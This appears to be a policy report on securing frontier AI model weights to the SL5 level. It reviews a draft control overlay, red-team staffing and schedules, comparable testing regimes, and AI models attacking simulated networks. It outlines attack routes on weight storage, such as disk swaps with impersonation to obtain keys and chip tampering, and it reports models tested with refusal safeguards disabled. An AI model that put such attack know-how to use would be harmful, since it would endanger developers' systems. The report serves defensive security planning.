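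| Remler: adversarial testing | The Department of Energy | Chinese AI systems | | |
| Banerjee and Aarne: break-in | Intelligence agencies | Training data, computing clusters and development systems | Periodic | |
| Banerjee and Aarne: tampering | Private machine-learning security firms | Isolated copies of training systems | Periodic | |
| Rosen and Covino: weight security | | Data centres that hold weights | | |
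| Rosen and Covino: red-teaming | CISA and the NSA, using AI | Federal networks | | |
| Federation of American Scientists: weight security | | Model weights | | Security in line with their strategic value |

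## How the SL5 Task Force turned the top level into controls

None of the think tanks wrote requirements that a developer could put straight into a building contract or an order for chips. The SL5 Task Force started that work in March 2025. That month, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit that works on technology and national security, told the White House it was leading an effort on what AI developers would need to reach SL5 (IST, 2025).

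### The group and its reasons

Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, led the task force, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It had about 40 members in May 2025. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and staff from data centre companies. A second group, made up of industry executives, advised on direction. The draft standard thanks the head of security at OpenAI, a deputy head at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse it. Developers that may one day have to meet the standard therefore helped to write it, which should make it practical but also gives them a say in how demanding it is.

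IST's *Annual Report 2025* says the institute "incubated" the task force, which may since have left IST. The page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* from MATS, a research training programme, lists Thiergart as chief executive of a lab named Security Level 5 and a former senior director at IST.

RAND had said that its benchmarks were not a standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wanted something firmer because they want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A shielded building takes longer than six months to build, so someone has to specify it now.

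The result is version 0.1, a preliminary draft that is no more binding than RAND's benchmark. Unlike the benchmark, though, it has numbered requirements that Fenwick can copy into a contract and hold a supplier to.

### Filling in the government's blanks

The draft is an overlay on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the US government's catalogue of security controls. A control is a short instruction, such as to inspect equipment for tampering. NIST groups controls into families, each with a two-letter code, and adds optional enhancements, whose numbers appear in brackets. US federal agencies outside national security must follow the catalogue by law, according to MSSP Alert's *NIST Widens Security, Privacy Framework Beyond Federal Government*. NIST dropped "Federal" from the current edition's title because it wanted companies to use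 the catalogue too.

Many controls contain blanks. PE-3(8), for instance, calls for access control vestibules (pairs of interlocking doors) at locations that each organisation chooses. An overlay keeps NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. In PE-3(8), Thiergart and colleagues specified every entry and exit point of a "Red Zone", their term for the hardened areas that hold SL5 systems.

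The SL5 Task Force gives three reasons for writing its controls as an overlay on an existing catalogue. High-security organisations already trust the catalogue, those that use it will find the overlay easier to adopt, and readers can quickly see what SL5 adds.

The overlay covers 43 controls in ten families, which is only part of what SL5 needs. Later versions will add most of the rest from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned prototype of a web tool, also treats SL5 as IL6 with some different choices and some new controls.

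### Why buildings, chips and staff came first

Thiergart and colleagues began with the controls that a developer must plan years ahead. Chips are the clearest example. At SL5, an AI chip has to block access to its memory, even from its host computer. According to the draft, this protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's processor, and commercial chip makers don't claim to resist physical attacks. Manufacturers can't add stronger protection once a design has gone to the factory, so a developer that wants it has to request it while the next chip is being designed.

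Buildings are nearly as inflexible. A Red Zone needs an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio signals, and its own power conditioning so that nobody can learn anything from the electricity supply. The draft borrows these rules from the US intelligence agencies' standards for secure rooms. Meanwhile, developers are committing to buildings that don't meet them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, the think tank behind *After Mythos*, warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

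Preparing staff takes time because the developer has to create a vetting system. Thiergart (2025) argued in a May talk, *Security*, that government clearances are too slow for AI companies, which also employ many foreign engineers they can't replace. The draft therefore sets up five private sensitivity levels. The company interviews people at the top level, who handle the weights, has them fill out a long disclosure form, and screens them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state, and list whether government help is needed as an open question.

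### The controls that involve checking

Nine parts of the draft call for testing, inspection or verification. The table combines NIST's text with the task force's additions. "Supplier" means whoever makes the component, which for in-house software is the AI company.

| Requirement | Subject | Tester and independence | When | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-11: developer testing | Counterfeits, origin of parts, settings, physical condition | The supplier; no independence required | At every stage after design; frequency left blank | Proof that the supplier followed its test plan, and the results |
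| CM-7(5): authorised software | Code that runs with direct access to the weights | No tester named | Before deployment | None specified, though the code must carry a digital signature |
| SR-5(2): assessment before acceptance | A sample of AI chips | The buyer or an outside body | Before acceptance | Documented findings |
| SR-6: supplier reviews | Suppliers' security, quality and trustworthiness | The buyer or an outside body | Continuously | None specified |
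| SR-10: inspection | Critical hardware, using X-rays and electrical tests | No inspector named | Before first use, then periodically | None specified |
| SC-7(10): exfiltration tests | Whether data can get out | No tester named | Frequency left blank | None specified |
| IA-3 and SI-7(15): attestation | Each AI chip's identity and software | Another machine, which needn't trust the host computer | Before sensitive data reaches the chip, and continuously | Signed start-up measurements; a tamper-evident log |
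| AC-4(9): human review | Incoming data that automatic filters have flagged | Human reviewers; no independence required | When a filter raises an alarm or fails | Samples of hostile content, under a related control |
| Building accreditation (not a NIST control) | Red Zones | The company's own security chief or site manager | No interval given | None specified |

No control in the table requires Fenwick to let an outsider in. NIST's commentary mentions penetration testing for three of these controls (SA-11, SR-5(2) and SC-7(10)), but only as one method among several. An organisation could choose X-rays or a document review instead and still comply.

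The exfiltration tests come closest to RAND's proposed attempts to send data out of the protected setup, but the task force's guidance on them is almost entirely about a physical limit on how fast data can leave. It does not specify who should run the tests. Organisations fill in whatever the draft leaves blank, so Fenwick could decide that testing once every five years is enough.

The accreditation rule is the weakest. A government authority accredits the government's own secure rooms, but under the draft, Fenwick's security chief would approve a building that Fenwick had paid for and urgently wanted to use. Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance". The SL5 Task Force still listed the question on its *Open Questions* page after updating its web version in June 2026.

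### The missing family

NIST's catalogue covers this problem in its Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA) family. The family includes independent assessors, under CA-2(1), and penetration testing, under CA-8. Three enhancements to CA-8 add an independent testing team, red-team exercises and attempts to get into the building. The SL5 draft uses no controls from the CA family, and it has no penetration-test control, red-team control or adversary emulation.

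Thiergart and colleagues give no reason specific to red teams. They explain more generally that this version covers only what takes years to prepare, and that most controls from existing high-security baselines will also be necessary. Penetration testing will probably return when they map SL5 to IL6. *Security Control Baselines*, a table from the catalogue's previous edition, already lists penetration testing for systems in the highest of three impact categories. They have not decided whether the mapping will also add red-team exercises, or how strong the team would have to be.

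Doubt about the value of red teams is an unlikely explanation, since the task force seems to regard the subject as important and unfinished. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart suggested that policymakers support work towards SL4 and SL5 by having the intelligence agencies do red-teaming. The MATS page also lists red-team frameworks, infrastructure and standards "at the SL5 level" among possible projects for new researchers.

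An ordinary penetration test can reasonably be left for later, because Fenwick could arrange one in a few weeks. A red team inside an SL5 building is harder to arrange because of the draft's own rules. Anyone without the top sensitivity level needs a continuous escort in a Red Zone, and the escort must log everything the visitor does. A simulated break-in under escort would reveal little, so Fenwick would have to either vet the testers to the same level as the people who handle its weights or write an exception to the escort rule that no real intruder could exploit. Both need planning before the building opens, and by the task force's own criterion, that is an argument for including red teams in the first version.

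### From a sentence to a test

SR-5(2) has the most specific guidance of the testing controls. Under NIST's text, an organisation must assess a component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it. Thiergart and colleagues narrow this to a sample of AI chips and name three features to verify: the host computer cannot access the chip's memory, the chip can prove its identity and what it is running, and the chip rejects unsigned firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). A separate control, SA-4, ensures the purchase contract allows for the assessment.

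Suppose Fenwick has ordered 10,000 chips. The draft doesn't prescribe a procedure, but under one that fits its wording, an assessor might pick 60 chips at random from the first delivery.

1. **Memory.** The assessor stores a long random number in the chip's protected memory, takes full control of the host computer and tries to read the number back by every route the hardware offers. The chip passes if no attempt succeeds. The assessor then switches the protection off and tries again. If the number still doesn't appear, the reading tool was faulty and the pass was worthless.
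2. **Proof of identity.** The assessor sends the chip a fresh random number and asks for a signed report that includes it, so that the chip can't replay an old answer. The signature must match the manufacturer's key. After a change to another approved version of the firmware, the report must change as well.
3. **Firmware.** The assessor alters a single bit in a genuine firmware file and tries to install it, then tries a file with no signature and one signed with the wrong key. The chip must refuse all three, even though the assessor controls the host.

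Fenwick keeps the serial numbers, firmware versions, tools and results, so that someone else can repeat the work after an update.

This is a good test, and a somewhat hostile one, since it assumes that an attacker already controls the host. It would reliably find a design flaw, because every chip would share it, but it would be much less likely to find sabotage. If a spy agency had altered ten of the 10,000 chips, a random sample of 60 would have about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, Fenwick would have to test about 2,600. An altered chip might also behave perfectly until it received a secret signal, so the assessor could test it and still pass it. The draft relies on X-rays, checks on suppliers and protection during manufacture to deal with that threat, and doesn't specify a sample size.

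### Assessing controls and attacking a system

An assessor checks whether each listed control exists and works, while a red team trying to reach the weights may use or ignore any of those controls. Their results can differ even when both do their work well.

Under the draft, each link between Fenwick's buildings needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The draft counts suppliers as different if different companies produce the devices, which an assessor can confirm from the labels and certificates. But if both companies bought their random number generator from the same subcontractor, and a foreign agency could predict its output, Fenwick would still meet the requirement even though its two devices protected the traffic no better than one. A red team that took both devices apart would have a chance of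 noticing the shared generator.

Other weaknesses lie between controls, so testing each control separately would miss them. The draft puts machines with direct access to the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each in one building, with a hardware limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. If Fenwick set the limit at the 50 gigabytes a month in RAND's benchmark, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leave by cable, but a van could carry it out on disks in an afternoon.

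An assessor would find that the limit holds, the disk is encrypted, and two people approved the transfer, as the draft requires. A red team would target the van. It might swap the disk for a blank one at a petrol station, then phone the receiving building, pose as a colleague from the other site, and say that the disk has failed and a recovery engineer needs the key. If two custodians agree to release the key, the red team gets the weights even though the two-person rule was followed. If they refuse, Fenwick has learned how its custodians respond to an impostor, which it could not have learned from a checklist.

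Thiergart and colleagues recognise a version of this problem inside the chips. They require developers to prevent "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually permitted operations to get data out. The draft has no matching test for combinations of people, disks and buildings.

Attacks can also miss weaknesses, because a red team needs only one way in. Once the team has the disk and the key, it has no reason to measure radio signals from the server racks, and a gap in the shielding could go unnoticed for years. An assessor using the draft would measure the racks because the draft requires shielding, and could do the same at every other developer, which makes the results comparable. As of version 0.1, though, Fenwick would have written instructions only for the assessor.

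## Who could imitate a top-tier state, and how often

The think tanks that want red teams disagree about whether to staff them with private specialists, former state operators, serving intelligence officers or a mixture. American military commands, American nuclear plants and European banks already undergo mock attacks, which provide some evidence of what such teams can do and how often they can do it.

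### Four possible teams

A commercial team is the easiest to arrange, because Fenwick could sign a contract next month without waiting for a new law. The firm may also employ some of the best people. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) saw many master-level members of military red teams leave for commercial jobs in fiscal 2018, just as demand for them was growing, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon's red team hackers need more time, personnel and money* (2019). The weakness is that Fenwick chooses the firm, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, so a firm that embarrasses Fenwick every year may lose the work to a more lenient competitor.

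Former state operators know things that a list of techniques doesn't teach, such as how long to stay quiet after breaking in and when to abandon a tool. But they can't bring their agency's tools with them, they are still bound by secrecy obligations, and their knowledge goes out of date. They would probably work for a commercial firm, so Fenwick might get both the operators and the firm in one contract. That team could plan like a state but would use a private company's tools.

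A serving government unit has the equipment, knows which companies foreign services are currently targeting and how, and doesn't depend on Fenwick for money. However, it needs Fenwick's consent or a law to run the test, and officers who spend six months attacking Fenwick can't work against a real adversary during that time. It also has a conflict of interest, since an intelligence agency might want Fenwick's model for itself.

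DOT&E already uses a mixed team for its hardest assignments. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, describes a group of master-level operators from military red teams, national laboratories, universities and industry. Their work that year included the F-35 fighter, aircraft transponders and nuclear command networks. A similar team at Fenwick could include an NSA officer who knows how a foreign service operates and an engineer who knows how AI training clusters work, but its members may not be allowed to tell each other everything.

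| | Commercial team | Former state operators | Serving government unit | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Bought or built, including some zero-days | Those of their current employer | State tools | State tools that the agency is willing to expose |
| Secret knowledge | Little | Some, but ageing and hard to share | Current | Current, for members with clearances |
| Independence from the developer | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Strong | Strong if the government pays |
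| Legal authority | A contract | A contract | Consent or a law | A contract, plus consent or a law |
| Supply of staff | Small, but the pay is good | Smaller | Small, and needed elsewhere | Draws on all three groups |
| Developer's willingness | High | High | Doubtful | Moderate |

A mixed team looks like the best choice for imitating a state, mainly because only a mixed team combines current intelligence with knowledge of AI systems. A commercial team would do for a first exercise, since Fenwick doesn't need the NSA to test its defences until they can stop consultants.

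### Flaws that an agency might keep

A developer might worry that an agency will find a serious flaw in a widely used server program and keep it secret to use against foreign targets. Fenwick would then remain vulnerable to any other state that discovered the flaw. This kind of secrecy has caused harm before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, and within weeks the WannaCry ransomware was using it to spread around the world.

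Much of what a red team finds at Fenwick would be useless anywhere else. The NSA can't use Fenwick's unlimited power-monitoring line against a foreign ministry, for example, so it has good reason to report that weakness. The agency can look for flaws in common products in its own laboratory, so Fenwick wouldn't make it any more open by refusing the exercise.

This argument is convincing for Fenwick's own mistakes but less so for shared software, where the agency's two jobs do conflict. A written agreement could help. The agency might promise to report every flaw it discovers during the exercise, and to submit any it already knew and used there to the government's existing review of which flaws to keep secret. It could also advise Fenwick to put another defence in front of the server program without explaining why. But a stricter agreement would make the agency more likely to withhold its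 best tools.

Fenwick might also fear that the agency will keep a way back in. European banking rules, discussed below, require testers to remove their backdoors, delete stolen passwords and keys, and tell the bank which accounts they took over. An agreement with an agency could copy these rules, but Fenwick would have trouble confirming that a skilled intelligence service had left nothing behind. Private-sector members of a mixed team could at least watch the clean-up.

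In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress for the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) asked for clarity on how agencies treat sensitive information that developers provide voluntarily, including when it might become public. The testimony was about sharing information on threats, but the concern would apply more strongly to a report on how to steal a company's weights.

### The Pentagon's shortage of red teams

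DOT&E has run a programme of mock attacks on American military commands since fiscal 2003, and its annual reports are the best official evidence on whether red teams can portray an advanced state. They have described much the same problem for years:

- In fiscal 2019, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the military's red teams and state attackers, and warned that unrepresentative tests could give commanders "a false sense of confidence".
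- In January 2022, Breaking Defense (2022) quoted DOT&E's list of the most frequent gaps, which included too little time on the network, limited tools, unrealistic rules and a lack of planning for a whole campaign.
- The fiscal 2022 report blamed persistent shortages of money and staff. DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls* linked the problem to private companies hiring people away.
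- In fiscal 2023, DOT&E said the teams had lost many of their experienced operators over several years, and that replacing them would take many more.
- In March 2026, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* still called for more red teams and for full staffing of the existing ones. It also wanted testers with more expertise in cloud systems, radio links and AI.

The skills on the 2026 list are close to those a team attacking Fenwick would need. DOT&E has a reason to emphasise shortages, because it is asking for more resources. It is also describing the military's red teams, whereas Nevo wants to use the agencies that carry out real operations. Those agencies' capacity is secret, and they may well have better people. But DOT&E's evidence makes it hard to assume that the government has many expert attackers with time to spare for AI companies.

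In fiscal 2023, the outer defences of most commands worked well, but red teams that got past them generally achieved their aims. DOT&E concluded that a persistent adversary would probably get through any outer defence eventually. This supports RAND's advice to give testers a login.

The length of a test makes a large difference. Many military tests last one or two weeks, but DOT&E has also developed long campaigns in which red teams explore networks quietly and wait. One in 2023 lasted about six months and used three red teams, which worked across several regions and used real intelligence to choose targets. The teams then handed their access to the attackers in two large exercises. By fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the programme was running more than 70 events a year, six of them long campaigns. It also sent teams to get into military buildings nine times,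 and at several sites they found weaknesses that would have let an intruder attack the network.

Red-team tests have limited realism even when the network's owner and the red team work for the same government. DOT&E has complained that those in charge of exercises and networks seldom allow fully representative attacks, and has suggested that simulated networks may be the only acceptable place for them. Secrecy also limits realism, because much of what the government knows about its most capable opponents is too highly classified for testers to use fully. Military red teams can't always get this information, so Fenwick's consultants are unlikely to.

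As of fiscal 2023, the Pentagon had been unable to independently test the commercial clouds that hold its classified data because cloud providers restricted access to their infrastructure. Its contracts and recent legislation both required such tests. A clause in a government contract may therefore not be enough to get a red team into Fenwick. The Pentagon's experience is especially relevant because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which hold some of those contracts, also run data centres for AI.

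### Banks and nuclear plants

The European Union requires its most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which a red team imitates the groups most likely to attack the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* sets out the procedure. An outside intelligence company first studies the firm and proposes likely attackers. The firm then chooses at least three scenarios, of which at most one may be hypothetical, and the red team attacks the firm's live systems.

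Only a small group at the bank knows about the test, which has a code name, and the ordinary security staff learn of it afterwards. If the red team gets stuck, the group can give it a "leg-up", such as a login or access to an internal network. This is similar to the zero-day cards Nevo suggested, and it shows that a regulator can allow such help in its rules.

The whole procedure is slow:

| Stage | Time |
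|---|---|
| The bank prepares and defines the scope | Up to 6 months after the regulator's notice |
| The intelligence company does its research | About 4 weeks |
| The red team attacks | At least 12 weeks |
| The defenders write their report, and both sides replay the attack | Up to 10 weeks |
| The bank submits its findings and repair plan | Up to 8 weeks after the regulator accepts the reports |

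A test with the shortest permitted attack takes about 60 weeks if the bank uses all the time available, not counting the regulator's reviews. Repairs may come after that.

These tests are thorough by commercial standards but small next to a state operation. An outside red team needs at least a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each. Three people working for 12 weeks provide 36 person-weeks of labour, compared with about 5,200 from an operation of RAND's fourth class, which has 100 people working for a year. The regulation also lets a bank hire less qualified testers if it can show that no qualified ones are available, so the Commission evidently expected some shortages.

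FMA's *DORA*, guidance from the Austrian financial regulator, says critical firms should expect a threat-led test every three years. They also test critical systems at least once a year, and run extra tests after major changes or incidents. Some firms may use their own staff as the red team, provided they bring in outsiders for every third test. On a three-year cycle, such a firm might see an outside team only once in nine years. (The largest euro-area banks must use outsiders every time.)

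After the test, the bank has to explain the root cause of each weakness, propose a repair with an expected completion date, and name who is responsible for it. The regulator then certifies that the bank carried out the test properly. The test has no pass mark, so the bank can get this certificate even if the attackers took everything they were looking for.

The Bank of England launched a similar scheme for banks, called CBEST, in 2014. Accredited private firms carry out the attacks, and supervisors take part throughout. Banks don't pass or fail this test either, and each agrees a repair plan, which its supervisors follow up. The supervisors decide which banks to test and when, so they can ask for another test sooner if a bank worries them.

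In mock attacks on American nuclear plants, a specially trained force drawn from the industry's own security staff tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. Attackers and defenders use laser weapons that register hits, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge the result. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires these exercises at each plant at least once every three years. The NRC must make sure the operator corrects any serious weakness they reveal.

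The nuclear exercises show that a regulator can compel private companies to admit attackers, even ones who look dangerous. But plants know roughly when the attack is coming, partly so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. The attackers also come from the industry they are testing, and the 2005 law requires the NRC to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. More importantly for Fenwick, NRC rules don't require plants to defend themselves against an enemy state, so the mock force never has to imitate one.

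| Regime | Attackers | Interval | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military commands | Military red teams, sometimes with outside specialists | Varies, with a long campaign for each command every year as the goal | Classified report and help with repairs |
| EU financial firms | Private firms or, in some cases, the firm's own staff | About every three years | Repair plan for the regulator |
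| UK banks | Accredited private firms | Supervisors decide | Repair plan, which supervisors follow up |
| US nuclear plants | A mock force from the industry | At least every three years | The regulator makes sure the operator fixes serious weaknesses |

None of the four uses an intelligence agency to attack private companies. The military comes closest to imitating a top-tier state, but it is also the one that reports a shortage of people who can do it.

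### Yearly, quarterly or continuous

A quarter has 13 weeks and the attack in a European bank test takes at least 12, so Nevo's quarterly schedule would leave at most one week between attacks. Under the bank rules, Fenwick's analysts would have to replay the first attack while the second was under way. If each test took the full 60 weeks, Fenwick would usually have four or five in progress at once.

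The agencies would also have trouble keeping up. Quarterly attacks on five frontier developers would mean 20 exercises a year, more than three times the number of long campaigns that DOT&E's programme ran for the entire military in fiscal 2025. The teams would probably repeat old attacks to save time. In one set of assessments, DOT&E found that red teams hadn't had enough time to prepare the range of attacks that the adversary they were portraying would use.

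Some repairs also take longer than a quarter. If Fenwick has to move a server room away from an outside wall, it probably won't have finished by the time the agencies come back.

The argument for quarterly tests is that developers change their systems quickly. In a year, Fenwick might open a new cluster, hire several hundred people and change the software that handles its weights. A test from last January would have covered little of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes three real security incidents at Anthropic. In March, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. In April, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model itself. None involved stolen weights, but they show how many mistakes a company can make between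 annual tests.

Continuous testing would catch more of them. RAND already asks for it starting at SL3, done mostly by the developer's own staff, who can check a new server on the day it arrives. But people who attack the same company every day begin to share its assumptions. The defenders also get to know the red team, and after a year a Fenwick analyst might recognise its style and close the alert without investigating.

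Different kinds of test therefore need different schedules. The full imitation of a state, with break-ins and recruited insiders, is best done about once a year. DOT&E aims to support every command annually and has experience with a six-month campaign, which suggests that a yearly test is ambitious but possible. Five developers would need five campaigns a year, nearly doubling the number that DOT&E's programme now runs.

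A smaller team could return every quarter to retry the routes Fenwick says it has closed and examine anything new. This would keep the main benefit of Nevo's schedule, which is that managers can't put off repairs for long. Between these visits, Fenwick's own staff and software would test continuously. Any major change, such as a new data centre, would trigger an extra test, as it does for Austrian banks.

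Under this arrangement, the agencies might attack Fenwick from January to June, and both sides could replay the attack by early September. The smaller team would check the urgent repairs during those months. Fenwick could spend the autumn on the harder repairs while the agencies prepared for the following year.

### AI attackers at $168 a run

AI models can now do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them. In December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

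The test was serious because the network was hardened and nobody had planted a way in. Both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no human defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Even so, progress has been very fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an easier 32-step network, had done so in only three of ten attempts.

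*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial tester Irregular, found a similar jump in models' ability to attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite", so state operators may still be able to do things that the models can't.

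If Fenwick's network cost as much to attack as the institute's, nightly runs would cost about $61,000 a year. A real company's network is larger and would probably cost more, but even ten times that amount would be well below the $10 million budget of a single OC4 operation. Fenwick could test each change before it went live and retry every old attack after every repair.

Attackers have access to capable models too, which makes long gaps between tests more dangerous. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming that someone can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A flaw that appears in Fenwick's network the day after a quarterly test could be exploited long before the next one.

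To run nightly attacks, Fenwick would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse to hack, and this version would itself be worth stealing. It should run on a separate system with limited permissions, so that it can't become the insider that Withers warned about. If Fenwick's analysts see a harmless attack every night, they may also ignore a real one, so someone outside the team should keep a secret record of which attacks are tests.

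AI attackers also omit most of the methods that set RAND's top class apart, which involve buildings and people. A model can write a recruiter's messages, but spending $168 on it won't show whether a Fenwick engineer with gambling debts would accept $200,000, whether a guard checks badges at four in the morning, or whether someone altered a chip before delivery. AISI's result is also limited evidence that a model could stay hidden, because its simulated networks have lacked active defenders. AISI has noted that earlier networks also lacked defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts.

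Human testers and AI models could divide the work. A person could talk their way into Fenwick's data centre and plug in a small device, and a model could then attack the network through it. Fenwick could rerun the model's attack from the same device a hundred times, with different defences switched on, without staging another break-in. DOT&E began looking for tools to automate its red teams' routine work in fiscal 2023, when it was short of experts. If models handle most of the network testing, those experts can spend their time testing guards, suppliers and staff.

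### Tests of AI developers so far

Developers test their own security. Meserole lists penetration testing and red-teaming among the basic controls for advanced AI systems. OpenAI said it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls after early results suggested that a new model might have "Critical" hacking ability. In its framework, that can mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's account of its own testing doesn't establish how the company would fare against a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers' security at roughly RAND's SL3.

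Neither that essay nor Meserole's testimony describes a government offensive unit testing how well a frontier developer protects its weights. The think tanks' proposals don't cite a completed test of this kind either. The closest they come is the flaw that unidentified red-teamers reportedly found at OpenAI. The NSA works with AI developers against foreign spies, but that could mean sharing warnings rather than staging test attacks. If an agency has run such a test, it probably classified the results, and the developer would have had little reason to announce that its defenses failed.

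## Whether the evidence supports a claim of state resistance

Suppose Fenwick finishes an SL5 data centre in 2029 and wants to tell the government that the centre can keep out the strongest intelligence services. It could cite the experts behind RAND's benchmark, an assessor who confirmed that every measure is in place, or a red team that tried to steal the weights and failed. These would justify different claims, but none would justify the claim that no state can steal the model.

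### How the measures reached their levels

RAND drew its recommendations mainly from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four had previously worked at such companies. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats. The government staff probably knew the most about how states operate, but they made up less than a fifth of the group. The company staff knew what was practical but had a reason to prefer cheaper measures.

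The researchers scored the 38 types of attack by collecting estimates from the experts, showing them draft scores and holding workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack types, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not true averages. The researchers disregarded any score that known cases contradicted, for instance when an expert called an attack infeasible although similar attackers had already carried it out several times. Checking scores against known cases can reveal that an expert underestimated attackers, but it can't show that an attack is impossible.

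A score above 1, which means a chance of more than 20 per cent, counted as feasible. RAND then placed the defences against each attack at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry it out. Getting a trained agent hired, for example, scores 1 for criminal syndicates and 3 for standard state operations, so defences against planted employees first belong at SL4. Applying this rule to all 38 of RAND's scores gives the following result:

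| Level where the rule places the defences | Number of attack types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Social engineering; known flaws in out-of-date software |
| SL2 | 5 | Individual zero-days; tampering with equipment the company uses |
| SL3 | 14 | Bribery; wiretaps; zero-days at scale |
| SL4 | 8 | Planted employees; side channels; armed break-in |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover |

The rule yields almost no measures for SL5. Military takeover is the only attack that first becomes feasible at that level, and none of the measures SL5 adds would stop an army. The isolated network, formally verified hardware and weekly inspections must therefore have another basis.

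RAND says it also considered how measures interact, the need for several layers of defence, and factors that belong to no single type of attack. It settled the lists through repeated consultation instead of a strict formula. For example, side channels score 2 for standard state operations, so the rule would put the defences against them at SL4. The benchmark includes only simple precautions at that level, such as keeping the servers away from thin walls, and adds injected noise and time delays at SL5. That is a reasonable judgement, because the score rises to 3 for top-priority operations, but the rule alone doesn't produce it.

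The SL5 list therefore depends more on expert judgement than the lists for lower security levels do. It may still be right, but Fenwick can't present it as the output of a calculation.

The 20 per cent threshold also doesn't account for repeated attempts, which RAND points out raise the overall chance of success. An attack that works one time in five counts as infeasible, but if five separate operations each tried it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 67 per cent. Most of the OC4 operations that a top cyber power runs each year would have other targets, but Fenwick's weights would be worth more than one attempt.

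### Scores for an average company

The scores are based on an average company with only SL1 protection, so they are useful for deciding which dangers to take seriously but are not estimates of anyone's chance of getting into an SL5 data centre.

RAND gives OC5 attackers its top score of 5, a more than 80 per cent chance of success, for using individual zero-days. But RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several other steps remained. So the score doesn't mean that these attackers have a more than 80 per cent chance of stealing the weights, even from the average company, and it isn't an estimate for Fenwick.

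The SL1 assumption has one exception. If an attack targets a particular defence, the experts were to assume that the victim has that defence. The score of 4 for reaching an isolated network, a 60 to 80 per cent chance for an OC5 operation, therefore applies to a company with an isolated network. This is worrying for Fenwick, whose SL5 plan relies on one. But the imagined company is otherwise ordinary, whereas Fenwick would also have armed guards, inspect its cables every week and forbid anyone to work alone with the system. RAND published no comparable scores for a company with all these measures.

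The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues came closer to the question Fenwick needs answered. Twenty experts answered yes or no on whether each attack on a developer's research secrets was feasible and whether defences could mitigate it. The researchers turned the answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets to get "gap scores", which helped them find levels that were too weak or too strong.

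Asking about the defences as well as the attacks is a clear improvement, but the result still measures expert opinion. If 12 of 20 experts think a defence would work, that doesn't mean it stops 60 per cent of attacks. The study also concerns secrets that people can carry in their heads, so its scores don't transfer directly to a file of several terabytes.

### "Can likely thwart" and "could plausibly be claimed to thwart"

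RAND defines its highest level, SL5, more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations in the matching class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations in its own class.

The SL4 definition describes the system itself, so if Fenwick's defences meet it, most OC4 operations against them should fail, and someone who could observe enough operations could check. The SL5 definition describes what a person could reasonably claim about the system, and a reasonable claim can turn out to be false. If Fenwick followed the best advice available in 2029 and lost its weights in 2030, it could still argue, correctly, that its system had met the SL5 definition the whole time.

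Both definitions also include the word "most". A system that stopped six out of ten top-priority operations would meet that condition, although a single successful operation would mean losing the weights permanently.

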